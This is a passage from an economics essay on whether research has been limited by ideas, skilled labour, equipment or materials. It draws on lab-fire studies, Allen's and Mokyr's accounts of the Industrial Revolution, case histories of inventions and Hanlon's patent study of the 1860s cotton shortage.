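Their findings are easy to reconcile with Waldinger's, because a department can recover by renovating its laboratories and hiring other scientists, even though a scientist whose life's collection has burned may never replace it.

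### Is specialised equipment stored thought?

Since scientists make their specialised equipment themselves, it might seem to be thinking in another form. More thinking would then produce more of it, and its loss would be no evidence of a separate limit. The model that Baruffaldi and Gaessler use gives this idea some support. Let S be a scientist's stock of specialised equipment, G the generic equipment, and i the share of time that the scientist spends on building. The stock grows each year by

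$$\dot{S}=iG$$

and the scientist's research output is

$$R=(1-i)\,V S^{b}$$

where V is how promising the topic is and b is how much specialised equipment matters. Both V and G decline with age. Scientists do best to build first and publish afterwards. After a fire they have to build again, but with older machines and on a topic past its best, so it is not worth rebuilding everything. Suppose that V and G fall by 5 percent a year, b is one half, and a scientist with a long career ahead loses the whole specialised stock after ten years. The scientist will then rebuild only about 60 percent of it, and output will settle about 22 percent below what it would have been.

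In this model, specialised equipment is produced using only the scientist's time and generic equipment. But a scientist's time includes much besides thinking. The laboratory heads survived with their knowledge intact and presumably could have designed the same experiments again, but they had lost the product of years of building, breeding and collecting. One scientist lost DNA and RNA samples from critically endangered species, which thinking could not restore. Another had spent six years developing six one-of-a-kind instruments. Better thinking might have shortened that work considerably, but somebody would still have had to build and test the instruments.

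More thinking could also help indirectly, by finding a faster way to produce a strain of mice or a good question that can be studied without one. Scientists who changed topic partly recovered, which is some evidence that finding another question works. Baruffaldi and Gaessler believe that some knowledge is lost along with the equipment. Specialised equipment is therefore best described as stored research labour, including thinking, combined with materials and waiting time.

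A fire in 1989 separates the effect of supplies from that of thought more cleanly, because it cut scientists' supply of mice but left their ideas and skills intact. The Jackson Laboratory in Maine was the world's largest breeder of research mice, supplying more than two million a year to over 11,000 scientists. On 10 May, the fire killed about 400,000 mice and cut production to about 41 percent of capacity. *Fire & Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) reports that production did not return to full capacity until mid-1991. No strain was permanently lost, because the laboratory kept its founding stocks elsewhere.

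Publications using 43 strains in short supply fell relative to those using 44 unaffected strains, and they did not recover when the supply did. Preliminary results for individual scientists suggest that they published less when they could not get their mice, especially if no other strain would do, and that they moved to topics new to them. The lasting fall in papers using the scarce strains therefore partly reflects scientists changing topics, and it overstates the harm to research as a whole. But anybody could order these mice, so the fire suggests that losing generic supplies does little harm only if they are replaced quickly.

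### An estimate for the American economy

Growiec and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between research capital and research labour for the whole American economy from 1968 to 2019. They used the same type of formula as Whitfill and Wu, and measured new ideas by the number of patent applications.

Their method relies on what happens to costs as capital becomes more plentiful. Each extra unit of capital is then worth less. If capital and labour are complements, its value falls so fast that total spending on capital shrinks relative to spending on labour, even though there is more capital. If they are substitutes, relative spending on capital rises. In symbols,

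$$\ln\frac{rK}{wL}=\text{constant}+\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,\ln\frac{\Gamma_K K}{\Gamma_L L}$$

where r is the yearly cost of a unit of capital, w is the wage, and Γ_K and Γ_L are how productive a unit of capital and a unit of labour are. With σ at 0.75, the fraction in front of the last term is minus one-third. Doubling productivity-adjusted capital per researcher would then lower the ratio of capital costs to wages by about 21 percent. Growiec and colleagues fitted this equation and the production formula to the data together.

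Their two preferred versions put σ at 0.79 and 0.76, which implies that capital and labour are complements. In both, the productivity of capital rises and falls in a long wave. Other assumptions about productivity gave estimates of 0.74, 0.84, 0.99 and 2.5, and the last would make the inputs substitutes. The preferred versions fit the data much better, and their σ stayed below 1 when total factor productivity growth or highly cited patents replaced patent applications. But some of the data are assumptions. Growiec and colleagues set the yearly cost of capital equal to the real interest rate on government bonds plus 15 percent for depreciation, and in one of the preferred versions they fixed capital's share of research costs at a third, because they had no reliable figures.

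Capital grew faster than labour in their data, so their conclusion that capital was scarce depends on the estimated productivity of each. In the preferred versions, researchers became about 1.1 percent more productive a year, while capital became 1.3 to 1.6 percent less productive on average. After adjusting for this, labour grew by about 3.2 percent a year and capital by only about 2 percent. In the version where both kinds of productivity follow a steady trend, capital became slightly more productive, and adjusted capital grew faster than adjusted labour. That version fits less well, but the different result means that the conclusion depends on productivity trends that nobody observed directly.

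### What the official series contains

A more serious problem is that K, the measure of research capital, includes researchers' salaries. Growiec and colleagues describe research capital as equipment, ranging from researchers' computers to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. But they calculate it by adding up official figures for R&D investment from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, and subtracting depreciation. The BEA treats R&D as an asset in its own right, produced with labour and capital, and generally values it at the cost of producing it, including researchers' salaries.

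According to BEA's *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (2014), research an organisation does for its own use is valued at cost, while research bought from others is valued at its market price, which still has to cover the seller's wage bill. Equipment enters mostly through its depreciation, according to SSTI, an American science and technology policy non-profit. A firm that hires a chemist therefore adds the whole salary to R&D investment, but if it buys a microscope, it adds only each year's depreciation. In *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*, Moylan and Okubo (2020) describe accumulated R&D investment as a stock of knowledge and list equipment and buildings as separate kinds of investment.

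Labour makes up most of R&D spending, so most of this "research capital" must be past research labour. The growth rates support this reading, since research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and real R&D spending by 3.3 percent.

The elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 therefore describes how well current researchers can replace the results of fairly recent research. Researchers plausibly need earlier results to build on, and Charles Jones's equation already allows for this through the stock of ideas, but needing earlier results is different from needing more machines. Growiec and colleagues conclude that new ideas require more sophisticated laboratory equipment, which may be true, but their data cannot support it. The alternative capital series in their appendix has the same problem because it uses the bureau's own estimates of the stock of R&D. A proper test would need separate figures for the instruments,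 laboratories and computers used in research, which might have grown at a very different rate from the R&D stock.

### Different periods and fields

In university physics, chemistry and mathematics between the 1930s and the 1970s, people mattered at least as much as buildings, and outstanding people were much harder to replace. In laboratory research from the 1980s to the early 2010s, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine, shortages of equipment and materials held back scientists who still had all their knowledge. The later studies did not measure how much losing people would have harmed research, so this evidence does not establish that the main limit shifted from people to equipment. The evidence reviewed here provides no sound estimate of how scarce research equipment has been in the American economy as a whole since 1968.

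The evidence also leaves out most industrial research. Firms carried out at least two-thirds of American R&D in the four decades up to the early 1990s, according to Moylan and Okubo, but the studies of disasters cover universities and research institutes. They also count papers, which measure technological progress only indirectly. A firm can often buy a missing machine if the machine exists and the expected profits from it cover the price. How scarce equipment is in industry therefore depends partly on what machines cost compared with the labour and fuel they save.

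## Wages, fuel and machine costs in the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution began in eighteenth-century Britain with machines for spinning cotton, steam engines, and furnaces that smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal. Economic historians still disagree about why it began there and not in France or India. Robert Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, attributes it mainly to prices. British workers were expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal or replaced workers became profitable there first. Joel Mokyr thinks Britain's advantage was useful knowledge and craftsmen who could turn it into working machines. If prices were decisive, more inventors in France would have made little difference unless they could have made the machines much cheaper.

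### Dear labour and cheap coal

In the late fifteenth century, building labourers earned about the same all over Europe. By the eighteenth century, labourers in London earned more than those almost anywhere else, which Allen attributes to Britain's growing overseas trade. But a high wage may not make a machine worth buying if the machine is expensive too. The choice depends on the ratio of the wage to the yearly cost of owning the machine, which is its price multiplied by the combined rates of interest and depreciation. This ratio was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages. By the eighteenth century, labour was up to two and a half times as expensive relative to machines in England as in France, according to *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007).

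Coal was very cheap near the British mines. When a British firm copied the French method of making plate glass, the director of the French works thought the British firm could never compete, because English workers expected so much meat and beer. But coal cut its fuel costs to a sixth of the French level.

Allen argues that the prices of labour, capital and energy (factor prices) influenced how people designed things as well as what they bought. English potters used kilns that were cheap to build but let most of the heat escape through a hole in the top. Chinese potters, who paid far more for fuel, built kilns with connected chambers, so that the same heat could fire several batches. Each design suited local prices, and neither was better engineering in general.

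Allen thinks most of the famous machines were based on ordinary ideas, and that the hard part was making the machines work well enough to sell. That took years of paid work, which made sense only if the machine would be profitable to use and enough users would buy it. The Dutch also had high wages but no cotton industry. Belgium had coal mines, but according to Crafts (2010), *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, Allen considers its coal industry too small to have justified developing the steam engine.

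The first successful steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712, fits this account well. It relied on research into air pressure, much of it done by Italian, German and French scientists. But the engine burned so much fuel that it was mainly used to pump water out of coal mines, where it could run on coal too poor to sell, and Britain had the largest mining industry in Europe. British engineers then spent more than a century improving it. Pumping engines burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727, while the best engines of 1847 burned only 3 pounds. By then the price of coal hardly mattered, and the engine was profitable in countries where the original would have made no economic sense. Allen sees the same pattern in cotton, where a machine that was at first barely profitable even in Britain improved until it was profitable almost everywhere.

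### The spinning jenny

Allen works out his argument in most detail for the spinning jenny, the first widely used machine for spinning cotton. With a spinning wheel, a woman drew out a loose strand of cotton by hand and let the turning spindle twist it into yarn, one thread at a time. The jenny had a row of spindles driven by a single wheel, and a sliding bar with clamps that drew out all the strands together. James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver from Lancashire, built the first one in the mid-1760s. The model that women bought for home use soon had 24 spindles and cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling.

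A woman who bought a jenny paid its price J at once and then saved labour every year until it wore out. Allen calculates the yearly return r at which the savings are just worth the price:

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{w\,\Delta L-m}{(1+r)^t}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \Delta L=YD\left(1-\frac{1}{P}\right)$$

Here w is a spinner's wage for a full day, ΔL is the number of full days of labour saved per year, and m is the yearly maintenance cost, which Allen sets at a tenth of the jenny's price. He assumes the jenny lasted ten years. Y is the number of days on which the woman spun, D is the fraction of a full day she spent spinning, and P is her hourly output on the jenny relative to that on a wheel.

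In Allen's central case, a woman spins on 250 days a year for 40 percent of a full day, and the jenny triples her output. This saves 250 × 0.4 × ⅔, or about 67 full days of work a year. At the English wage of 6.25 pence a day, that work is worth 417 pence. Subtracting 84 pence for maintenance leaves 333 pence a year on a jenny that cost 840 pence, a return of 38 percent.

| | England | France | India |
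|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | About 1,450 pence | Estimated from an index of capital prices |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | About 4.66 pence | Assumed to be half a male labourer's |
| Yearly return | 38 percent | 2.5 percent | −5.2 percent |

Other investments returned about 15 percent, so a spinning jenny was a very good purchase in England and a bad one in France and India. Adoption followed the same pattern. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, and France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support, although Britain imported only about 1.6 times as much raw cotton as France. French manufacturers knew about the machine, because a government inspector had sent his son to Lancashire to get one in 1771, and officials then promoted copies of it.

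Allen estimates that the spinning jenny cost no more than £500 to develop, including three years of Hargreaves's living expenses. At an interest rate of 15 percent, each jenny in the English calculation was worth about £3.50 more to its owner than it cost, so about 145 of them would have repaid the £500. In France each jenny would have lost money, so no number of sales could have repaid the development cost. Hargreaves collected little of the English gain. He could not enforce his patent because he had sold jennies before taking it out, and mobs destroyed several of his machines.

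### How much depends on the wage

Some of the numbers in this calculation are guesses. Allen based the jenny's maintenance costs and lifetime partly on a similar hand-operated machine in India in the 1950s, and he priced the 24-spindle jenny at half the cost of a larger workshop model. Crafts repeated the calculation with other wages and machine prices.

| Spinner's wage for a full day | Return at the English price of a jenny | Return at the French price |
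|---|---|---|
| 6.25 pence (Allen's English figure) | 38 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 4.66 pence (Allen's French figure) | 24 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 3.75 pence | 15 percent | −5 percent |

A 40 percent cut in the wage turns an excellent investment into a marginal one. The table also undermines the claim that low wages kept the jenny out of France, because the price of the machine mattered at least as much as the wage. A jenny bought at the English price would have been profitable even at French wages. At the French price, it would have fallen just short of profitability even at English wages.

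Working time matters just as much. Crafts finds that the French return rises to 18 percent if women used the jenny for half a day on 300 days of the year. Ugo Gragnolati and colleagues objected in 2011 that a woman with a jenny would probably have kept working the same hours and made more yarn, which would make the jenny profitable in both countries. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepts that this is more realistic but replies that making more yarn also means more work preparing the cotton and winding the thread. When he counts this work, he finds that the jenny is again profitable only in England.

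Crafts also raises a problem of timing. At English machine prices, a wage of only 3.75 pence was enough to make the jenny profitable, and on Allen's own data it would have been profitable from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. It would also have been profitable in Philadelphia, with a return of nearly 30 percent, though the American market may have been too small to justify inventing it there. Something besides wages must explain why nobody developed a successful jenny for a hundred years.

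### What spinners earned

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute the wage Allen used. In *Losing the Thread*, they assembled 4,283 observations of spinners' daily earnings between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Some come from travellers and social commentators, and others from account books recording what employers paid. After adjusting for the date, the fibre, and the spinner's age and sex, they found that earnings in the account books were about 37 percent lower than the commentators claimed. Allen's 6.25 pence comes from one of these commentators, Arthur Young. If the true wage was lower by the same proportion, it was about 4 pence, and the return on a jenny was about 17 percent, barely above what other investments paid.

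Allen replies that the low figures mostly reflect part-time work. He had put full-time pay at 8 pence a day for much of the century but assumed that the typical woman worked 40 percent of full time, earning 3.2 pence a day. He points out that this is close to the average Humphries and Schneider found after 1730. Allen also objects that their evidence on output came largely from spinning schools and charities, whose workers were learning or too unproductive to support themselves. In the one commercial workshop in the sample, workers spun more than 10 pounds of yarn a week, compared with 1 to 3 pounds in the charity schemes.

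Humphries and Schneider answer that the workshop made poor yarn for very low pay, and that spinners were often poor women who could not afford to turn down work. They think many women spun full days when employers had fibre to give them and did other work when there was none. The two sides also draw different estimates from Richard Guest, who wrote in 1823 that spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 cost 9 pence. Allen divides this by the daily earnings of female servants and concludes that a woman could spin almost a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider instead use the number of helpers Guest said each weaver needed, and get little more than half a pound. In Thomas Jefferson's records, enslaved women in Virginia also spun half a pound of cotton a day, working from dawn to dusk.

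For the jenny, though, the daily wage matters less than this argument suggests. In Allen's formula, the value of the labour saved is

$$w\,\Delta L=(wYD)\left(1-\frac{1}{P}\right)$$

and wYD is simply what the woman earned from spinning in a year. A woman who made 625 pence would get the same 38 percent return whether she had worked 100 full days at 6.25 pence or 250 full days at 2.5 pence. If 3.2 pence was the pay for a full day, the return was 9 percent for a woman who spun the equivalent of 100 full days a year, but over 50 percent for one who spun 250, as long as the heavier use did not wear out the machine sooner. Low daily pay damages Allen's case only if yearly earnings were low as well, and nobody has good evidence on how many days spinners worked in a year.

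The evidence on piece rates is more damaging. Employers paid by the pound, so their costs depended on the piece rate and not on how long the spinning took. A shortage of spinners should have raised that rate, but Humphries and Schneider find no rise in the decades before the jenny. Allen had earlier reported that daily earnings peaked at 12 pence at about the time of the great spinning inventions, but he has since left that figure out. Rising spinning costs therefore do not explain why the inventions came in the 1760s. The comparison with France could still hold, because it depends on the difference between the two countries and not on change over time, but testing it properly would also require records of actual payments to French spinners.

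Humphries and Schneider suggest that the jenny may instead have appealed to employers because it let cheap child workers produce as much as women. Adults found the early jennies awkward to use, while children of nine to twelve managed them easily. This is also an argument about labour costs, but one in which low wages encouraged mechanisation.

### Mokyr's alternative

Mokyr accepts that inventors wanted to make money. As Crafts summarises his 2009 book *The Enlightened Economy*, he objects that an employer gains as much by saving a pound on materials as by saving a pound on wages, so high wages give no particular reason to look for labour-saving machines. He also cites Christine MacLeod's work on patents, in which she classed only 21 percent of inventions as intended to save labour even at the end of the eighteenth century. Mokyr argues that factor prices might affect the direction of invention,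 but that the amount depended on what people knew and could make. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda add in *Precocious Albion* that many inventions were new or much better products. Chlorine bleaching, gas lighting and the marine chronometer (a clock accurate enough for navigation at sea) are hard to explain by the price of labour.

In Mokyr's account, the Enlightenment encouraged people to experiment, work on practical problems and publish what they found. Britain also had unusually good craftsmen, who could build and improve what inventors described. Mokyr (2021) credits the apprenticeship system with producing them.

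Allen tested the first part of this account with a sample of 79 inventors. About half had some connection with Enlightenment science. These connections were common among inventors who worked on steam but rare in textiles and metals, which had a much larger effect on the economy. Hargreaves had none. Crafts considers this only a partial test, because Mokyr's argument depends heavily on the small improvements that followed each breakthrough, and most of the craftsmen who made them are anonymous.

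The second part is easier to support, because the machines that came after the jenny were much harder to build. Any competent carpenter could make a jenny, but Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, needed metal rollers and finely cut gears, and Arkwright employed clockmakers for five years to design them. A 1799 policy insuring a textile mill for £2,950 valued the "clockmaker's work" at £950 and the wheels and shafts that supplied the power at £350. James Watt, whose steam engine needed an accurately bored cylinder, thought the chief obstacle to building engines was always the smiths' work.

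### A test across English counties

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared the explanations across the 41 counties of England. The estimates here come from their 2020 working paper. They tried to explain the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. They measured wages by the pay of farm labourers in the 1760s, and mechanical skill by the number of mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties in the 1851 census who had been born in each county. Most of these men would have trained in the 1790s.

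Skills, wages and access to markets together account for about 70 percent of the differences between counties in the share of men working in textiles. That share was about 21 percent higher in a county with 10 percent more mechanics. It was about 44 percent lower in a county with 10 percent higher wages, though with so few counties the plausible range is 20 to 60 percent. Literacy, the number of banks and distance from coal explained almost none of the remaining differences. Gloucestershire dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics, and by 1851 West Yorkshire had taken its place.

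Mechanics might have trained in these counties because the mills were already there. To check this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged their apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. They predicted the number of mechanics from these fees, then tested whether the predicted number, rather than the actual one, was related to textile employment. The results were similar but less precise. They also repeated the test on trades that had hardly changed, such as shoemaking and food processing, and found no effect of mechanical skill. If counties had more mechanics merely because they were prosperous, some of these trades should have employed more people there too.

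Coal did matter in metalworking. Doubling a county's distance from a coalfield lowered the share of young men in the metal trades by about 14 percent, while the number of mechanics made no clear difference to that share. Coal may also have affected textiles indirectly, since counties twice as far from coal had roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer mechanics. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to the long history of metalworking around the coalfields. Early cotton mills ran mostly on water power, and steam drove at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton spinning in 1800. Cheap coal probably helped the cotton industry more by heating the forges where people learned to work metal than by powering the mills.

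The wage result comes from comparing counties within England, so it shows where the textile industry settled but is weaker evidence on why England mechanised before other countries. It seems to contradict Allen directly, because if expensive labour made machines worth having, the high-wage south should have mechanised first, and instead its textile industry declined. But a Lancashire mill could sell yarn all over England, so once the machines existed, an owner would naturally build where wages were low. The same owner might have had no use for the machines if wages everywhere had been as low as in Bengal. Textile employment is also not a direct measure of mechanisation, let alone invention. Weavers still worked almost entirely by hand until the 1820s, and the figures leave out the women and children in the mills.

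### What prices and skills explain

Prices explain the adoption of machines better than their invention. The French had working jennies, official encouragement and a large cotton industry, but hardly used the machine. Ignorance cannot explain this, and Allen's calculation gives a plausible reason, even if the exact returns are unreliable. But the jenny seems to have been worth inventing for a century before anyone succeeded, and the price of spinning was not rising when Hargreaves invented it. The delay might have been due to too small a market, a shortage of people able to develop such a machine, or bad luck.

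The case of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson shows how hard it is to choose between the two accounts. He built an automatic loom and, around 1750, a lathe that anticipated British designs by forty years, but French industry adopted neither. Allen thinks the loom failed because it did not pay at French prices. Kelly and colleagues think Vaucanson lacked the mechanics to turn his ideas into usable technology. Both could be true, because a shortage of mechanics makes machines expensive. Kelly and colleagues report that highly skilled workers cost considerably more in France than in England. This may partly explain why a jenny cost over 70 percent more in France, although such a simple wooden machine should not have needed many of these workers. Some of the price difference in Allen's account may therefore have come from a difference in skill. Allen, however, traces the skill back to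 prices, because well-paid Britons bought the watches that kept so many gear-cutters in work.

Whatever its origin, this skill does not fit neatly under either thinking or capital. French engineers wrote better books on machinery than the British did, but France could not make steel files as good as Britain's, despite repeated government efforts. How to run a furnace or file a casting true was largely unwritten, and people learned it over years of working beside someone who knew how. This skill belongs to the hands-on part of research labour. The county evidence therefore supports the view that skilled people were scarce, but not the narrower view that ideas were scarce.

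Better design could still have overcome unfavourable prices. On Allen's figures, a spinning jenny in France would have earned a 15 percent return if it had cost about 28 percent less. British engineers made a much larger saving with the steam engine, cutting its coal use by more than 90 percent. But this took 120 years, and at each stage someone had to build the new engine and measure how much coal it burned.

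## Inventions that waited for materials and tools, and inventions that did not

Historians can help tell a shortage of materials from a shortage of ideas by counting the years between when the last material, part or tool an invention needed became available and when somebody made the invention work. If the gap is short and several people succeeded independently, the missing item was probably what had held the invention back, because people were ready to use it as soon as it arrived. A gap of centuries suggests that nobody had thought of the invention, or that nobody wanted it.

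The gap also limits how much extra thinking could have helped. If an engine appeared two years after the metal it needed, more engine designers could have brought it forward by at most two years, unless they also found a way to get the metal sooner.

The hard part of judging whether an invention came late is deciding when the wait began. Jason Crawford, in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, counts only from when an invention was technically possible and somebody would have paid for it. He once thought flag signalling at sea had come oddly late, in the late 1700s. Then he learned that sailors needed telescopes to make out the flags, so the count starts much later. Crawford also allows for ordinary delays, since inventors are few, busy and slow to hear of one another's work. He considers a wait of several decades normal for the eighteenth and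 nineteenth centuries, and centuries normal before that.

Crawford allows for such long delays that hardly any invention counts as late, and he cannot readily think of one that does. But the delays he treats as ordinary were largely due to a shortage of research effort. If an invention took fifty years because few people were working on it, more researchers would have shortened the wait, even if that wait was normal for the time.

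Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, used the AI model Claude to estimate how early a wide range of inventions could have appeared. The economist Alex Tabarrok summarises the results in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Most useful inventions came fairly soon after they became possible. Aeroplanes, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, which existed from about 1880. Powered flight was therefore feasible by the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. These are a language model's estimates of what might have happened, so no single date is very reliable.

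### Watt's cylinder

In Newcomen's steam engine, steam filled the cylinder and a spray of cold water condensed it, so that air pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam lost much of its heat reheating the cylinder. In 1765 James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. But Newcomen had sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water, and Watt could not do this in a hot cylinder. His piston had to fit closely all the way down, so the cylinder had to be round and straight.

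For years Watt could not get an accurately bored cylinder. The engineer John Smeaton built a boring mill for the Carron ironworks in 1769, the year of Watt's patent, but according to Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills* it did not work well. Around 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a better one at Bersham in Wales. Its cutting head slid along a heavy bar that ran through the cylinder and had a bearing at each end. Watt could now promise a 72-inch cylinder with an error no larger than the thickness of a thin sixpence. His first commercial engines were running in 1776. In its catalogue entry *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, the Science Museum Group doubts that Watt's business would have succeeded without this mill.

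Some accounts, including the one in History of Information, date the cylinder mill to 1774, but Wilkinson's patent of that year was for boring cannon by turning the gun against the cutting tool. If the later date is right, the mill came ten years after the idea for the engine, and the engine followed about a year later.

Watt gained a wealthy backer at nearly the same time as the boring mill, when the manufacturer Matthew Boulton took over a share of his patent in 1774, so the missing tool may not have been the only obstacle. Grace's Guide also attributes the great advances in boring to the demand for steam-engine cylinders. Newcomen's engine had been running for 53 years before Watt thought of the separate condenser. If somebody had thought of it in 1730, the same demand might have produced a good boring mill decades earlier.

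### The jet engine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and passes the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. The turbine blades have to spin very fast while red-hot, and ordinary steel slowly stretches under those conditions. Running the engine cooler protects the blades, but then the turbine may produce barely enough power for the compressor.

Frank Whittle applied for a British patent on a jet engine in January 1930, and Hans von Ohain began work independently in Germany a few years later. Whittle's engine first ran in April 1937, and von Ohain tested a hydrogen-burning model the same year. An aircraft with one of von Ohain's engines flew in August 1939. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* dates their first running engines too late, giving 1939 for Whittle and 1938 for von Ohain.

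Two independent efforts succeeded in one year, after steelmakers had improved their heat-resistant steels, which is the pattern the test predicts when a material is the limit. But British metallurgists developed the nickel alloys for Whittle's engines only in the early 1940s, so a jet engine could run without them, although they made it last. Whittle had also spent much of the wait looking for money. His backers formed a company in 1936, and the engine ran about a year later. Alloys therefore probably limited the development of a durable jet engine, while more funding might have brought the first demonstration several years sooner.

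### Wood and string

The flying shuttle seems to have needed no new materials or tools. Weavers had always passed the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, from hand to hand. John Kay, who patented his invention in 1733, put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and attached cords to a handle so that a jerk of one hand sent it across. According to the Colne Valley Museum, one weaver could then make cloth much wider than an arm's length, and much faster. The historian Anton Howes points out in *Is innovation in human nature* that Kay added only "some wood and some string". Kay needed no science or special skill, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages.

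Howes quotes a later inventor, Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of weavers had worked for over five thousand years without speeding up this operation. Five thousand years overstates the wait, because Kay's device needs a loom on which the shuttle can cross in one movement. Elizabeth Barber, in *Boat shuttle*, traces the treadle loom, which made this possible, to Han China, between 206 BC and AD 220. She could not find out when the boat-shaped shuttle was added. European weavers had treadle looms by about the eleventh century. The wait was therefore at most about 1,900 years in China and roughly 700 in Europe, which is still far too long to blame on materials.

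Competitors pirated Kay's flying shuttle immediately, decades before the spinning jenny, so there were buyers even when yarn was scarce. Demand may still have been limited, because a weaver already used more yarn than one spinner could make, and faster weaving was worth less while spinning stayed slow. The law was also hostile to labour-saving machines, and angry weavers drove Kay out of the country.

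Howes thinks it had not occurred to anyone. He thinks people who look for improvements learned the habit from others. He describes a conference where the name tags kept flipping over, and only one person out of hundreds thought to write their name on the back as well. If he is right, what was missing was a kind of thinking that population size does not measure. More weavers with the same habits might have changed little, which would count against Kremer's assumption that everyone has the same chance of inventing something.

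Some scientific ideas also came later than they could have. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, scientists could have built a laser in the 1930s, but nobody did until 1960.

### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

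One reading of the list is that thinking was plentiful. If several people thought of each invention as soon as it became possible, another inventor would have added little, and progress depended on when the preconditions were met. But most of the preconditions were earlier inventions and discoveries, so a second reading is that more thinkers would have made every step happen sooner, including the preconditions, even if some duplicated one another's work. In Charles Jones's equation, λ is close to zero on the first reading, and below 1 but well above zero on the second.

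The list does not show which of these readings is right. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that it does not even show how common such cases are, because nobody counted the inventions with only one inventor. He collects estimates from other sources. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of American patents.

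Low rates like these suggest that most ideas have no one waiting to replace the original discoverer. If the chance p that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

which is between 54 and 67 percent.

The rate is much higher for major inventions. Potter examined about 190 from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had more than one serious attempt or workable description. In 72, more than one person succeeded or came close. Important problems attract more people, which probably explains much of the difference from Clancy's figures. Another reason is that Potter's broader count includes attempts made decades apart. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented something like a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its patent. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built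 one with the materials of the time.

Failures like Lilienfeld's are better evidence of a missing input than simultaneous successes are, because the inventor had the idea but no working device. However, they don't show what was missing. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and some of those attempts may have lacked only a better design.

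Mathematics needs almost no materials, so a long delay in solving a mathematical problem is hard to explain except by a shortage of thinking. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. As the Cold War ended, he asked a Soviet mathematician and found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy cites this as one of several signs that scientific communities isolated from each other did not simply make the same discoveries.

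### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

In all these cases several things changed at once. The American Civil War is closer to an experiment, because it cut off a material for reasons unrelated to British technology. In 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India supplied 17 percent. The Union navy began to blockade Southern ports in 1861, and by 1862 India supplied 74 percent of a much smaller total. British cotton output fell by as much as half.

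Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, and American gins, the machines that removed seeds, cut up the fibres. Dealers also added dirt and salt water to make the bales heavier. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) uses British patents to study how inventors responded. The figures here come from the 2014 manuscript.

He picked out three kinds of machine that dealt with these problems. They were gins, machines that opened and beat the cotton, and carding machines that removed dirt. He then compared them with 19 other kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre, using patents from 1855 to 1876. His equation is

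$$\ln(\text{patents}_{jt})=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{war}_t\times\text{Indian}_j)+\Psi_j+\xi_t+e_{jt}$$

where j is the kind of machine and t is the period. The terms Ψ and ξ allow for differences between machines and between periods that have nothing to do with Indian cotton, and e is the error. The coefficient β measures how much more patenting rose for the three kinds of machine than for the rest. Because the equation uses logarithms, the ratio is e^β, with e here the mathematical constant.

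| Patents counted | β, war years against pre-war years | Rise relative to other machines | Probability of such a result by chance, on the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 3.5 times | 5 percent |
| Those whose owners paid to renew them after three years | 1.81 | 6.1 times | 9 percent |
| Those that a leading patent journal mentioned | 0.89 | 2.4 times | 20 percent |

Including the post-war years in the comparison lowers the first ratio to 3.1. Hanlon considers the strictest test very conservative. When he tried every possible set of three of the 22 machines, almost none had a rise as large as the real one. The increase in patents is therefore well established, but the increase in good patents is less certain.

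Inventors had shifted their focus rather than become more inventive in general. Patents did not rise for weaving and finishing or outside textiles. Patents for preparation and spinning rose overall, so the new gins did not just replace other spinning inventions. The results do not show whether the extra effort came from people who would otherwise have invented something else. Hanlon also accepts that some of the new machines may have come from experience in producing such machines.

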